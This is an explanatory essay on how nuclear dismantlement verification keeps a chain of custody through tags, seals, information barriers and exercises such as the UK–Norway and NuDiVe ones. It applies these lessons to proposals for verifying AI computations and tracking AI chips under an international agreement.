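# Chain of custody in nuclear dismantlement verification as a model for tracking AI chips and model weights

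## How inspectors track a warhead through dismantlement

Nuclear dismantlement verification means confirming that a state has taken apart the nuclear warheads it promised to. It involves a host, the state whose warheads are under inspection, and an inspector, who may come from another state or an international body. The host cannot let the inspector watch technicians open a warhead, which would be the simplest proof, because the warhead's design is a national secret. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is also an obstacle, because Article I bars states with nuclear weapons from helping others to make them, and Article II bars states without such weapons from seeking or receiving that help.

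*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier arms control treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and dealt with warheads only indirectly, through counting rules. A treaty on the warheads themselves would require inspectors to follow small, secret objects through secret buildings. Two research programmes have worked out how inspectors might do this: the UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, and the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which began in 2014.

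An agreement on artificial intelligence might raise a similar problem. Developers train and run AI models on large numbers of specialized processors called AI chips. Training produces model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. A company or government that agreed to destroy chips or delete a model would have to convince outsiders that it had done so, but would not want to show them its weights, its customers' data or the inside of its data centres.

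### Custody, declarations and authentication

A chain of custody is an unbroken, checkable record that the item leaving a process is, or came from, the item that entered it. For a warhead, this means continuously documenting the condition and location of the weapon and its components until their final disposition, according to Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*.

Custody starts with a declaration, in which the host states what it holds and where. The declaration limits what inspectors can check. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a working paper by the two governments on their joint exercises, gives the example of a radiation detector that cannot test for a minimum mass of plutonium if the host has declared no mass.

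Authentication, a separate task from keeping custody, means establishing that an item is what the host says it is or, for measuring equipment, that it works as agreed. If a host puts a dummy in a container and declares it to be a warhead, inspectors could seal the container and keep perfect custody of it without knowing that the warhead is fake. Specialists use the term "initialization problem" for the difficulty of knowing that the first item is genuine.

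### Tags, seals and watched rooms

A tag identifies a container, and a seal shows whether anyone has opened it. In an exercise in Norway in June 2009, the hosts supplied the seals and might have had spares, so the inspectors mixed glitter into an adhesive, applied it to each seal shortly before use, and photographed the random pattern. Later they photographed the seal again and flicked between the two pictures, a technique called blink comparison, so that any difference would stand out.

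The comparison worked very well, but the seals themselves caused problems. Some peeled off painted walls, others were in places too awkward to photograph, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. Applying and checking so many seals also took a long time. Norway and the United Kingdom thought the method might be adequate for short periods but wanted new ideas for longer ones, because a host can use a state's resources to look for weaknesses.

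Electronic seals record more than non-electronic ones. The one used in the 2022 exercise ran a loop of optical fibre around the container and logged the date, time and duration of every opening. However, *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* (Dunn, 2017) reported that safety rules could limit electronic devices near an intact warhead because the devices might put energy into it. No seal of either kind shows what was in the container when it was closed.

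Inspectors also have to monitor the building, so they use cameras to record whether people or material enter or leave while they are away. The host must agree to each camera's field of view, and the cameras do not film the workbench. In 2009, the agreed views covered ceilings and doors that nobody was supposed to use.

A portal monitor is a pair of detector columns at a doorway. The model used in the 2022 exercise could detect 50 grams of plutonium without significant shielding. In a room sweep, staff use hand-held detectors before and after the work to search for radioactive material that should not be there. Using both gamma-ray and neutron detectors makes such material harder to shield. Sweeps are slow, though, and they work less well on covered objects than on bare ones. A host will put shrouds over sensitive tools, and inspectors cannot seal a tool that technicians are about to use.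 A shroud could hide a shielded container for carrying plutonium away, and the British and Norwegian teams left that problem unsolved.

All of this happens under managed access, the agreed procedures that let inspectors into a sensitive site while hiding what they may not see. The hosts in 2009 checked visitors' identities, took away their phones and watches, searched them with a metal detector and escorted them everywhere. They issued numbered notepads and read the notes before anyone left. Host staff also supplied the equipment, took the measurements and applied the seals while the inspectors watched. The drawback for inspectors is that they must rely on a detector that belongs to the other side. For the host, details that are harmless one by one may become sensitive in combination, so the two governments suggested that a host might agree to requests only "in principle" until it had seen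 all of them.

### One warhead, Steps 6 to 10

IPNDV has produced the most complete description of the process. The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, set up the partnership to bring together states with and without nuclear weapons. IPNDV's *Phase I Summary Report* (2017) divides the end of a warhead's life into 14 steps.

| Steps | What happens |
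|---|---|
| 1–2 | The host removes the warhead from its delivery system and stores it at the deployment site |
| 3–5 | The warhead travels to long-term storage, waits there, then travels to the dismantlement facility |
| 6–10 | The facility stores the warhead, moves it to the dismantlement area, takes it apart, moves the components and stores them |
| 11–14 | The components travel to other facilities, enter monitored storage, and go on to final disposition |

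The partnership started with Steps 6 to 10. On 27 June 2017, members of its working groups spent a day discussing how an imaginary warhead would move through those steps. They assumed that the host would comply fully, that the inspectors would have authenticated equipment ready on site, and that each dismantlement would take 14 working days.

At Step 6 the warhead arrives in a closed container. Inspectors attach tags and seals, compare the container with the host's records, and check the storage building against its design drawings for ways to remove the container unseen. The first measurement comes next. In the walkthrough, the inspectors wanted it to show that the container held more than 500 grams of plutonium or uranium, and that the material was more than 90 per cent plutonium-239 or 20 per cent uranium-235. An information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and releases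 only an agreed answer, would keep the rest of the data from them. They would also test for high explosive, but some participants doubted that the available detectors could show more than that explosive might be present. Others wanted to measure as soon as the container arrived, which was reasonable because inspectors don't know what the seals are protecting until the contents are measured.

In Step 7, the host moves the container to the dismantlement area. The inspectors do not watch the move for security reasons, so they rely on the seals and check them again when the container arrives.

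Before the container enters the dismantlement area at Step 8, the inspectors sweep the empty area and station a portal monitor near the entrance. The doors then close, and technicians take the warhead apart with no inspector present. The chain of custody breaks because the sealed object that went in no longer exists. French organisers of a later exercise told NTI that they chose to study Step 8 partly because this break is unavoidable and must not undermine the inspectors' confidence.

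Inspectors resume the chain of custody when the warhead's components leave the dismantlement room. The fissile material and the explosive come out in separate containers, and inspectors put new tags and seals on both as close to the door as they can. Empty containers and containers of electronics or tools also have to leave, and any of them could be used to smuggle out plutonium. Dunn recorded two possible solutions. Inspectors could check every container on its way out, or they could sweep the room again after the declared components had left but before anything else did, to make sure no plutonium remained to be smuggled out.

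At Step 9 the components move under seal to a second measurement. Uranium is easier to measure now that it is out of the weapon. Step 10 is temporary storage, where inspectors check the seals, repeat the measurements from time to time and make some random visits.

The participants concluded that this combination should allow an international team to monitor dismantlement. They accepted that some uncertainty would always remain, mainly because the inspectors never see the dismantlement itself. None of them would estimate how much confidence the process could provide or how much governments would need. Their conclusion is based on expert discussion, and they said several of the technologies still needed testing outside the laboratory. The process would also be slow. At 14 working days per warhead, a facility that handled them one at a time would dismantle about 20 a year and need 25 years for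 500.

IPNDV has since looked beyond these five steps. NTI reported that more than 50 participants from 19 countries met in Brussels in June 2022 for a tabletop exercise on the transport and long-term storage of warheads.

### Torland and Luvania

British and Norwegian teams had already tried many of these methods in the field. They invented a nuclear-armed country, Torland, and a non-nuclear one, Luvania. Torland declared that it would dismantle its last ten "Odin" gravity bombs and invited Luvania to verify the dismantlement of one. To reduce the risk of leaking real secrets, the teams reversed their real roles, with Norway playing Torland and Britain playing Luvania. They used radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that works on verification, observed the exercise.

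The first exercise, in December 2008, was a preliminary visit in which the inspectors saw the mock weapons complex and negotiated what they could do there. In *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*, Reistad, Burjan and colleagues (2009) concluded from this visit that inspectors cannot maintain a chain of custody without measurements and seals. A measurement gives evidence of what is in the container at one moment, and a seal that is still intact later indicates that the contents have not changed.

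Mayhew and colleagues describe two concepts, New Court and Warhead Passport, in which inspectors track declared warheads between declared sites but never measure the warheads directly. Both rely on the enormous effort a host would need to fake an arsenal whose size and locations other states already know something about. Nuclear powers would probably accept such a system more readily than one that required measurements. But it would not verify that warheads were dismantled, or even that the containers held warheads, so it does not overturn the UK–Norway finding for the task that Torland and Luvania had set themselves.

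In the full exercise, held over several days in June 2009, the host took the mock bomb apart in stages and presented its core in a different sealed container at each agreed point. The information barrier gave the expected result all four times. Any other container could leave only if ordinary detectors found no radioactivity in it. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process.

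That confidence rested on some generous conditions. Nobody authenticated the equipment that the host supplied, and none of the measures could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised. The teams also identified several moments when the host could have diverted material, but they doubted that a host would gamble on openings it could not have predicted and that were unlikely to recur. This argument is reasonable for one bomb but weaker for a campaign lasting years, in which a host could learn where the inspectors tend to make mistakes.

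A third exercise, held in December 2010 at a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, tested inspection under a less cooperative host. Britain now played Torland, with instructions to put security first and to respond to the inspectors rather than volunteer information. *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative*, the planners' account, reports that Torland refused to release maps of the site or details of how the weapon container was built. It allowed four inspectors at a time into the storage building, for no more than 75 minutes. The inspectors thought "facility" meant the room with the container in it, while the hosts meant the whole building, so changing into protective clothing used up inspection time.

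The two sides also tried random selection to address the problem of host-supplied seals. The inspectors picked two sets at random from the host's stock and took one away for destructive testing. The host held the other set, meant for the container, in a clear plastic bag so the inspectors could watch it. A host that had tampered with the seals could not have known which set would be tested. The selection worked, but both sides lost sight of the bagged seals at times before staff applied them.

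The inspectors finished the visit with low confidence in its results and could not identify the routes a host might use to divert material. The planners took this as evidence that a cooperative host is valuable. The comparison is loose because the 2010 exercise covered only a preliminary visit to one building and the teams had switched roles.

In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the governments of Norway and the United Kingdom distinguished trust from confidence. States may trust each other and still have little ability to detect cheating. A verification regime has to generate high confidence whatever the level of trust, and the governments argued that only agreed, unambiguous procedures can protect the regime if either side's behaviour changes.

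### The NuDiVe exercises

Germany and France wrote procedures of that kind for the Nuclear Disarmament Verification exercise, or NuDiVe, which they organised within IPNDV. The first exercise took place in September 2019 at the Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, 2020, *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification*). Experts from 13 countries took part. The Global Partnership, an international group that works against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, called it a success. The independent evaluators complained about how long the adhesive seals took, and recommended applying the procedures more flexibly.

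The second exercise, in April 2022, offered that flexibility and added better equipment. Seven inspectors and seven hosts took part, according to Universität Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022). The hosts represented "Ipindovia", a state reducing its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500. A source of barium and californium simulated about 50 grams of plutonium. A gamma-ray camera replaced the slow hand-held sweep of walls and floors. The organisers also introduced hashing for photographs and video. A host ran each file through an algorithm that produces a short fingerprint of its contents, and the inspectors' office received the fingerprint by voice so that inspectors could later check that nobody had altered the file.

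The exercise went wrong on its fourth day, just after the notional dismantlement. The procedures required the teams to seal the fissile-material container first, in the dismantlement room, but the teams agreed to deal with the other containers first. The hosts then suggested sealing the fissile-material container in an equipment room, and the inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader. The open container went into a room that nobody had swept, with one inspector watching among several hosts. One of the two cameras there failed for a few minutes. The terminal for the electronic seal also failed, and the hosts' technical staff brought in a replacement that nobody had declared authenticated.

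The inspectors could not determine with confidence that the dismantlement had taken place without diversion. For example, nobody had swept the cart under the container, so someone could have stuck material to the cart. The hosts accepted part of the blame but remained confident that no material had gone missing. According to Universität Hamburg, the evaluators pointed to poor preparation, which the pandemic had made worse, and to on-site decisions that the team leaders had not authorized. The evaluators wanted procedures to be followed more strictly.

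IPNDV's 2017 walkthrough had assumed that one measure can make up for the limits of another. Here, because of one improvised decision, the container left the swept room while the seal was missing, and the cameras could not make up for the loss of both. The organisers also noted that inspectors can repeat many checks if something goes wrong, but can hardly repair a lapse in moving and sealing the fissile-material container by repeating those steps.

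### From exercises to treaties

None of these exercises involved a real warhead. The NuDiVe exercises left out the high explosive because the building could not accommodate it. The players wanted the process to work, and even the difficult host of 2010 was following the planners' instructions. The accounts of the 2009 and 2022 exercises mention no staged attempt to steal material. The exercises are good evidence of which procedures people can carry out and where those procedures fail, but not of how often inspectors would catch someone determined to cheat.

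Mayhew and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that states had yet to implement verification of warheads themselves in any nuclear treaty. South Africa dismantled its own arsenal, but the International Atomic Energy Agency had to reconstruct past activities afterwards, with "any time, anywhere" access that few nuclear powers are likely to grant. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, has expired without a successor.

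The research continues on a modest scale. By 2024 IPNDV had 30 member countries plus the European Union. Its third phase was due to finish at the end of 2025, with a fourth planned for early 2026, according to Switzerland and the United States' *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). In its 2026 report, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation was still urging governments to support the partnership. A separate United Nations group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification should begin work in 2027.

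## Checking an object without learning its secrets

Inspectors must first confirm that an object is a real warhead, because tracking a decoy would not verify dismantlement. They have to solve this initialization problem without looking inside the container. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) expect states to refuse any inspection that reveals a warhead's design, whether or not the inspector's country has nuclear weapons.

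An object's provenance, or where it has been, can provide some evidence. If inspectors watch the host remove a warhead from a deployed missile and seal it on the spot, the host could deceive them only by keeping a dummy on an operational weapon. Delegates at a 2011 workshop held in London by Norway and the United Kingdom suggested that inspectors would gain more confidence from a regime covering more of a weapon's life. Checking provenance reveals little about a warhead's design, but it requires access to military bases and does not help much with warheads that have been in storage for years.

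Inspectors can also measure attributes, which are properties that any genuine warhead should have. For example, a treaty might require plutonium of a certain composition, or more than an agreed mass. But a plain lump of the right plutonium could pass the same test. AWE, the British nuclear weapons laboratory, found that radiation measurements gave less accurate results for more complex designs, such as two-stage thermonuclear weapons. It concluded that these measurements alone were unlikely to be robust enough to authenticate warheads under a global treaty, though they could support other evidence.

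A stricter test compares the object with a template, the recorded radiation signature of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A decoy would then have to reproduce the whole signature. But someone must first establish that the template warhead is real, so the initialization problem remains for that one object. Provenance could help if inspectors chose the warhead from a deployed missile. The recorded template is also a secret that somebody has to store. Alexander Glaser, who works on verification at Princeton University, has proposed keeping it on punched cards. Masks laid over the cards could reveal selected features, such as the total count in one energy range, and hide the rest.

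### The UK–Norway information barrier

British and Norwegian teams began designing an information barrier in 2007 to test an object's attributes. A gamma-ray detector stands beside the closed container and sends its readings to a battery-powered electronic unit. Each plutonium isotope gives off gamma rays in its own pattern of energies, so the unit can confirm that plutonium is present and estimate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which is high in weapons-grade plutonium. The unit compares the ratio with a threshold that both sides have agreed in advance and shows either pass or fail. The inspector never sees the readings or the ratio, because the host may regard the exact composition as secret.

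According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, the teams first worked with cobalt-60, as in their exercises, so they could discuss every technical problem freely. Hoibraten (2011) reports that each country built a prototype from the jointly agreed design. In autumn 2012 the teams measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, in samples of several hundred grams with a range of isotopic ratios. They then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 they tested it against internationally recognised standard samples.

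These tests showed that the device worked in a laboratory. An inspection is harder, because the inspector does not know the true ratio and cannot tell whether a failed result means a decoy or a genuine warhead with a ratio close to the threshold. In 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom were still working out how to interpret such results, and they stressed that the device was a research tool.

An American barrier tests a different attribute, whether the mass of plutonium exceeds a threshold. *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* (Kerr, Decman and colleagues, 2017) describes the device, a neutron detector that runs automatically after a start command and reports the result. American and British teams tested it extensively in 2013 and 2014. Requiring an object to pass both attribute tests would rule out more decoys than either test alone.

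### Trusting the device

The host worries that an information barrier could leak, because the electronic unit holds the data the host wants to protect for a few minutes, and a hidden component might store or transmit them. The inspector worries that the result could be faked. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) explains that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room could design the machine to show a green light on demand. Measures that reassure one side tend to alarm the other. For example, an inspector who took the unit home after a measurement might recover the secret, while a host that kept it overnight might alter it.

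Norway and the United Kingdom recommended that both parties design the equipment jointly and agree on a full specification, including the data to collect, the analysis to perform, and every detail of the hardware and software. Their teams wrote the software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in low-level assembly code, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. Even with a joint design, the parties have to keep the finished equipment under its own chain of custody, which the two governments called elaborate and time-consuming.

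Agreeing on a design also does not show that a particular unit follows it. Random selection, which the teams tried with seals in 2010, could help too. The inspector would choose one of the host's detectors for the measurement and another to dismantle. The dismantled detector would never have been near a warhead, so it could not reveal any secrets. This works only if the inspector can recognise a rigged unit after taking it apart, which is very difficult with a modern processor.

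An old processor is much easier to check than a modern one. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype built around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. The chip's features are so large and so few that scientists can check every transistor. Its designers also did not know that anyone would use it to measure warheads, so they had no reason to plant a hidden switch for that purpose. The prototype did all its analysis on Apple IIe hardware and could detect subtle differences between radiation signatures in two to three minutes, so simple electronics are fast enough for the task. Governments might still not accept them, because a state could try to substitute a modern copy of an old chip.

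Other researchers have tried to keep the secret out of the electronics altogether. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) describes a zero-knowledge protocol that confirms a match without recording the warhead's fingerprint. The host secretly preloads the detectors with the inverse of the counts that a genuine warhead would produce. Measuring a genuine warhead then brings every detector to the same total, which reveals nothing about the design. The inspector randomly chooses which preloaded detectors to use on the template and which to use on the object under test, so the host cannot prepare a false set for a decoy.

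R. Scott Kemp and colleagues proposed another physical method in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016). A beam of photons passes through the warhead and strikes a foil whose composition only the host knows. The inspector measures radiation from the foil, but cannot work out the warhead's design because the signal depends on the warhead and the foil together. With the same foil, a genuine warhead and a trusted template should give the same result. The inspector can use ordinary detectors because the foil disguises the signal before it reaches any electronics. Both physical methods require a genuine template.

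### A sealed room for AI computations

The trust problem is worse for AI chips. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify a chip's whole structure after manufacture. Any technique that could do so would destroy the chip.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a 2026 working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It draws on the nuclear record to argue that arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. It quotes Kemp and colleagues' judgement that there is "no accepted method for proving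 the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

That is a fair account of the research. Kütt and Glaser also wrote that no viable and widely accepted information barrier had emerged after almost thirty years. This is weaker evidence that rivals could never agree on one, because no treaty has yet required verification of warheads themselves, so no government has had to decide which device was good enough. Still, Cankaya's conclusion that nobody should have to trust the other side's chips is a cautious one for an engineer to draw.

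The system starts with network taps, simple devices on the links carrying data into and out of groups of AI chips. Each tap computes hash commitments, fingerprints like those the NuDiVe teams took of their photographs. Only the fingerprints, which do not reveal the data, leave the data centre. A glass splitter in the optical fibre gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends, so the host can recompute the fingerprints and confirm the tap has added nothing. The host keeps the underlying data and can declare in a manifest what each stretch of it represents.

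Later the inspector picks fingerprints at random and asks for the data they were made from. The host brings those data into a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three small groups of computers, one that the host trusts, one that the inspector trusts, and one from a third party. Each group confirms that the data match the fingerprints, reruns the original computation, and checks it against the agreement's rules, such as a list of permitted models. The groups then compare verdicts. If the verdicts match, the result leaves the room on a fibre that both sides can read; otherwise nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

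Cankaya cites two American systems for measuring warheads, CIVET and TRIS, as precedents for this room, because both process secret data and release only a restricted answer. Unlike in those systems, each side uses its own computers. The only parts both sides have to inspect are simple optical components and enclosures with no processors. Cankaya suggests making the components easy to swap, so that either side could send one to a laboratory without warning.

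Running the computation again also helps authenticate the weights. A fingerprint, like a seal, cannot show that the contents were genuine to begin with, but if the declared weights exactly reproduce the recorded output, they are very probably the weights that produced it. For exact reproduction, the host has to record details such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests processed together, because AI chips round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them. Cankaya has demonstrated this kind of replay on Qwen3 4B, a small language model.

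Checking a random sample reduces the inspector's work. If a share *p* of the recorded computations breaks the rules and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 checks and a violation rate of 1 per cent, the chance is about 95 per cent, however large the data centre is. But a low violation rate can still mean many violations. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day. A clean audit of 3,000 requests would rule out a violation rate above 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but 0.1 per cent of that traffic is about 17 million requests a day.

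Repeated audits reduce this gap. At 3,000 checks a day, a host that broke the rules in 0.001 per cent of its computations would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught within about 100 days. The calculation assumes that the screening software recognises every violation and that every computation goes through the taps. It does not cover undeclared chips in another building.

The parties would also have to decide how to interpret a failed check, since a mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a random hardware error. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck an agreement, but a cheat could easily pass off violations as errors if all mismatches were excused. Cankaya wants tests to establish the normal error rate and an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches, but does not specify the procedure.

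### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues also begin with hash commitments, but they would check the data in a data centre that the parties jointly build, maintain and guard, preferably in a neutral country. The host would send encrypted data there. The centre would check the data against the commitments, run the tests, send both sides the results and then delete the data. If either side feared an attack on the building, it might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the memory inside.

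The commitments could come from network equipment, much as in Cankaya's system, or from confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that hides data from the machine's owner and produces signed evidence of which code is running. Harack and colleagues would also use confidential computing inside the neutral centre, so their design relies more on chips that both sides have to trust.

The two proposals differ on whether secret data should leave the host's site. Cankaya would never allow confidential data to leave, even in encrypted form. That protects the host, but it puts the inspector's computers on the host's territory and creates a sensitive room to guard in every data centre. A neutral centre means fewer such rooms, but it holds everyone's secrets in one place. Harack and colleagues say that construction could start immediately, but that the security problems have no publicly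 known robust solution. They call the feasibility of such a centre a major crux for AI verification.

They also consider human assessors, who could settle cases that software cannot. Because a person's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, assessors might have to accept a ban on working for governments or leading AI companies for several years. In the most extreme version, they would live in isolation. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), a Lawfare article, centers on this contrast between software and people. People can inspect code down to the last byte and show that it keeps and transmits only what the task requires, but no one can guarantee the same of a human inspector.

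The argument is sound for software. But nuclear researchers had already replaced direct human inspection with a pass-or-fail device, and they struggled to show that its hardware did only what the design said. Deleting a secret in software works only if the hardware keeps no copy. Harack accepts much of this, and considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models but not designed to withstand a determined great power.

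### Assumptions and working prototypes

Each method leaves both sides with something to take on trust.

| Method | What the host must assume | What the inspector must assume |
|---|---|---|
| UK–Norway information barrier | The unit does not store or transmit its readings | The unit follows the agreed design, and the host has not faked the radiation |
| Cankaya's sealed room | The inspector's computers cannot send secrets out of the room | All relevant data pass the taps, and the host cannot secretly alter equipment in its own building |
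| Neutral data centre | Data are safe on the journey and in a building it does not control | The commitments cover the host's real computations |
| Confidential computing | Nobody can read the protected data through a flaw in the chip | The chip's signed evidence about its code is true |

Nobody has yet built Cankaya's whole system or the neutral data centre, but some components exist. Companies sell network taps, and Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network. Other parts need more work, including a tamper-resistant filter for hidden signals and a secure way to install the equipment.

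Cankaya's long-term alternative to the sealed room is a mathematical zero-knowledge proof, which could let the host show that it ran a computation correctly without giving the inspector's computers any secret data. Researchers have produced such a proof for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, but it took 803 seconds on a single AI chip. Harack and colleagues consider these proofs impractical at scale. Cankaya replies that an inspector who checks only a sample of computations needs only hundreds or thousands of proofs, although matching the chips' exact rounding inside a proof remains unsolved.

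Confidential computing has gone furthest in practice. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined ran a pilot with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and the AI company Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, on an Nvidia H100 chip. A researcher wrote the test using mock data, and both organisations reviewed and approved the code. The enclave received the model and test questions over encrypted links, and only the researcher received the results. The process took 28 minutes, of which the transfer and computation took just over one minute.

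The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. The researcher could see the model's architecture. The participants also had to trust the hardware and the Nvidia and Microsoft services that checked its signed evidence. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, but it put no real secrets at risk. Harack's claim that the approach could work at scale today goes further than Trask and colleagues, who said that larger groups of chips would create new ways for information to leak, which researchers still had to address.

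*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes another prototype, which runs AI safety benchmarks in enclaves on Amazon's cloud service. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later trial with real secrets, in which the evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. These organisations were cooperating, and the published accounts of the two OpenMined trials mention no attempt by any participant to break the system from inside.

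## Tracking and destroying AI chips

Rerunning a computation can expose a violation only on chips that the inspector knows about, so an agreement would also need a register of AI chips and a way to track each chip until the host destroys it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches such a system using existing methods from nuclear safeguards and missile treaties. Baker wanted to show that reliable chip accounting was possible, and said the sketch was not a policy suggestion.

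Two years later, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Cankaya also works, put similar ideas into treaty language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs. Article V covers existing chips, and Article VI covers new ones.

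### From the factory to the data centre

In Baker's system, every advanced AI chip carries a unique identifier, which serves as its tag. States report each chip's identifier, specifications and location to an international organisation. States may keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and elimination facilities or, for a limited time, in transit between them.

Custody begins at the factory, where a host could hide chips by under-reporting production. Baker would put instruments on the chip-making machines to record their output, compare the factory's purchases of materials with its declared production, and monitor the perimeter for undeclared shipments.

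Perimeter monitoring has a precedent in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Chips are harder to monitor this way because they fit in a pocket and chip factories also make processors for phones, so counting chips as the machines produce them would probably matter more than watching the gate.

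Scher and colleagues think the AI chip industry is concentrated enough to monitor. Most AI chips are made with one generation of manufacturing technology at the Taiwanese company TSMC, which probably only two or three plants support. Inspectors could also recognise current AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory. Under the draft, chips would be tracked from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. China's emerging chip industry would need the same monitoring.

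Chips are harder to follow in transit between those places. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies once had employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. That is a chain of custody much like a warhead's, but expensive and hard to extend to millions of chips. Baker suggests putting cameras and GPS devices on the vehicles. American authorities have already hidden location trackers in some chip shipments they thought were likely to end up in China, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

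For existing chips, Article V would require each country to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would submit a register of these clusters, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days. A host would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for the coalition's technical body to approve the move. Inspectors could watch the move, and the technical body could demand chain-of-custody records.

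### Checking the register by sample

Inspectors could not examine millions of chips one by one. Baker would have them pick identifiers at random from the register, ask the host to produce those chips, and check that each one is present and that nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the register lists *N* chips and *M* of them are missing. To have a probability *p* of asking for at least one missing chip, inspectors need *n* checks:

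*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

This is the calculation used for auditing a sample of computations, solved for the number of checks, with *M*/*N* as the share of violations. It assumes inspectors can pick the same chip twice, so it slightly overstates the number of checks needed.

If 10,000 of the 10 million chips on the register are missing, about 2,300 checks give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss. If only 1,000 are missing, they need about 23,000 checks. Raising the chance to 99 per cent doubles the number of checks in both cases. This looks manageable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks 25,000 seals a year, according to Baker.

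The number of missing chips that should worry inspectors depends on the agreement. Baker assumed in 2023 that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. Scher and colleagues set a much lower limit. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the largest training run their agreement allows. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days. Inspectors enforcing that limit would have to detect smaller losses, and annual rounds would usually come too late to stop the run. Monthly rounds would require about 276,000 checks a year.

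The host must also be unable to prepare for inspections, so Baker wants them at short notice and at random times. Data centres might have to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives, so that a host could not explain every missing chip by saying it had just left. The identifiers would also have to be hard to copy, or a host could put a missing chip's number on a cheaper chip.

### Location checks on exported chips

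The United States may soon require a more limited form of tracking, to stop chips being smuggled to China. The Chip Security Act would make exporters secure advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed it among three chip bills headed for the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the measures needed to join the package, and that the text was expected within days.

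The Semiconductor Industry Association, a chipmakers' group that includes Nvidia, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

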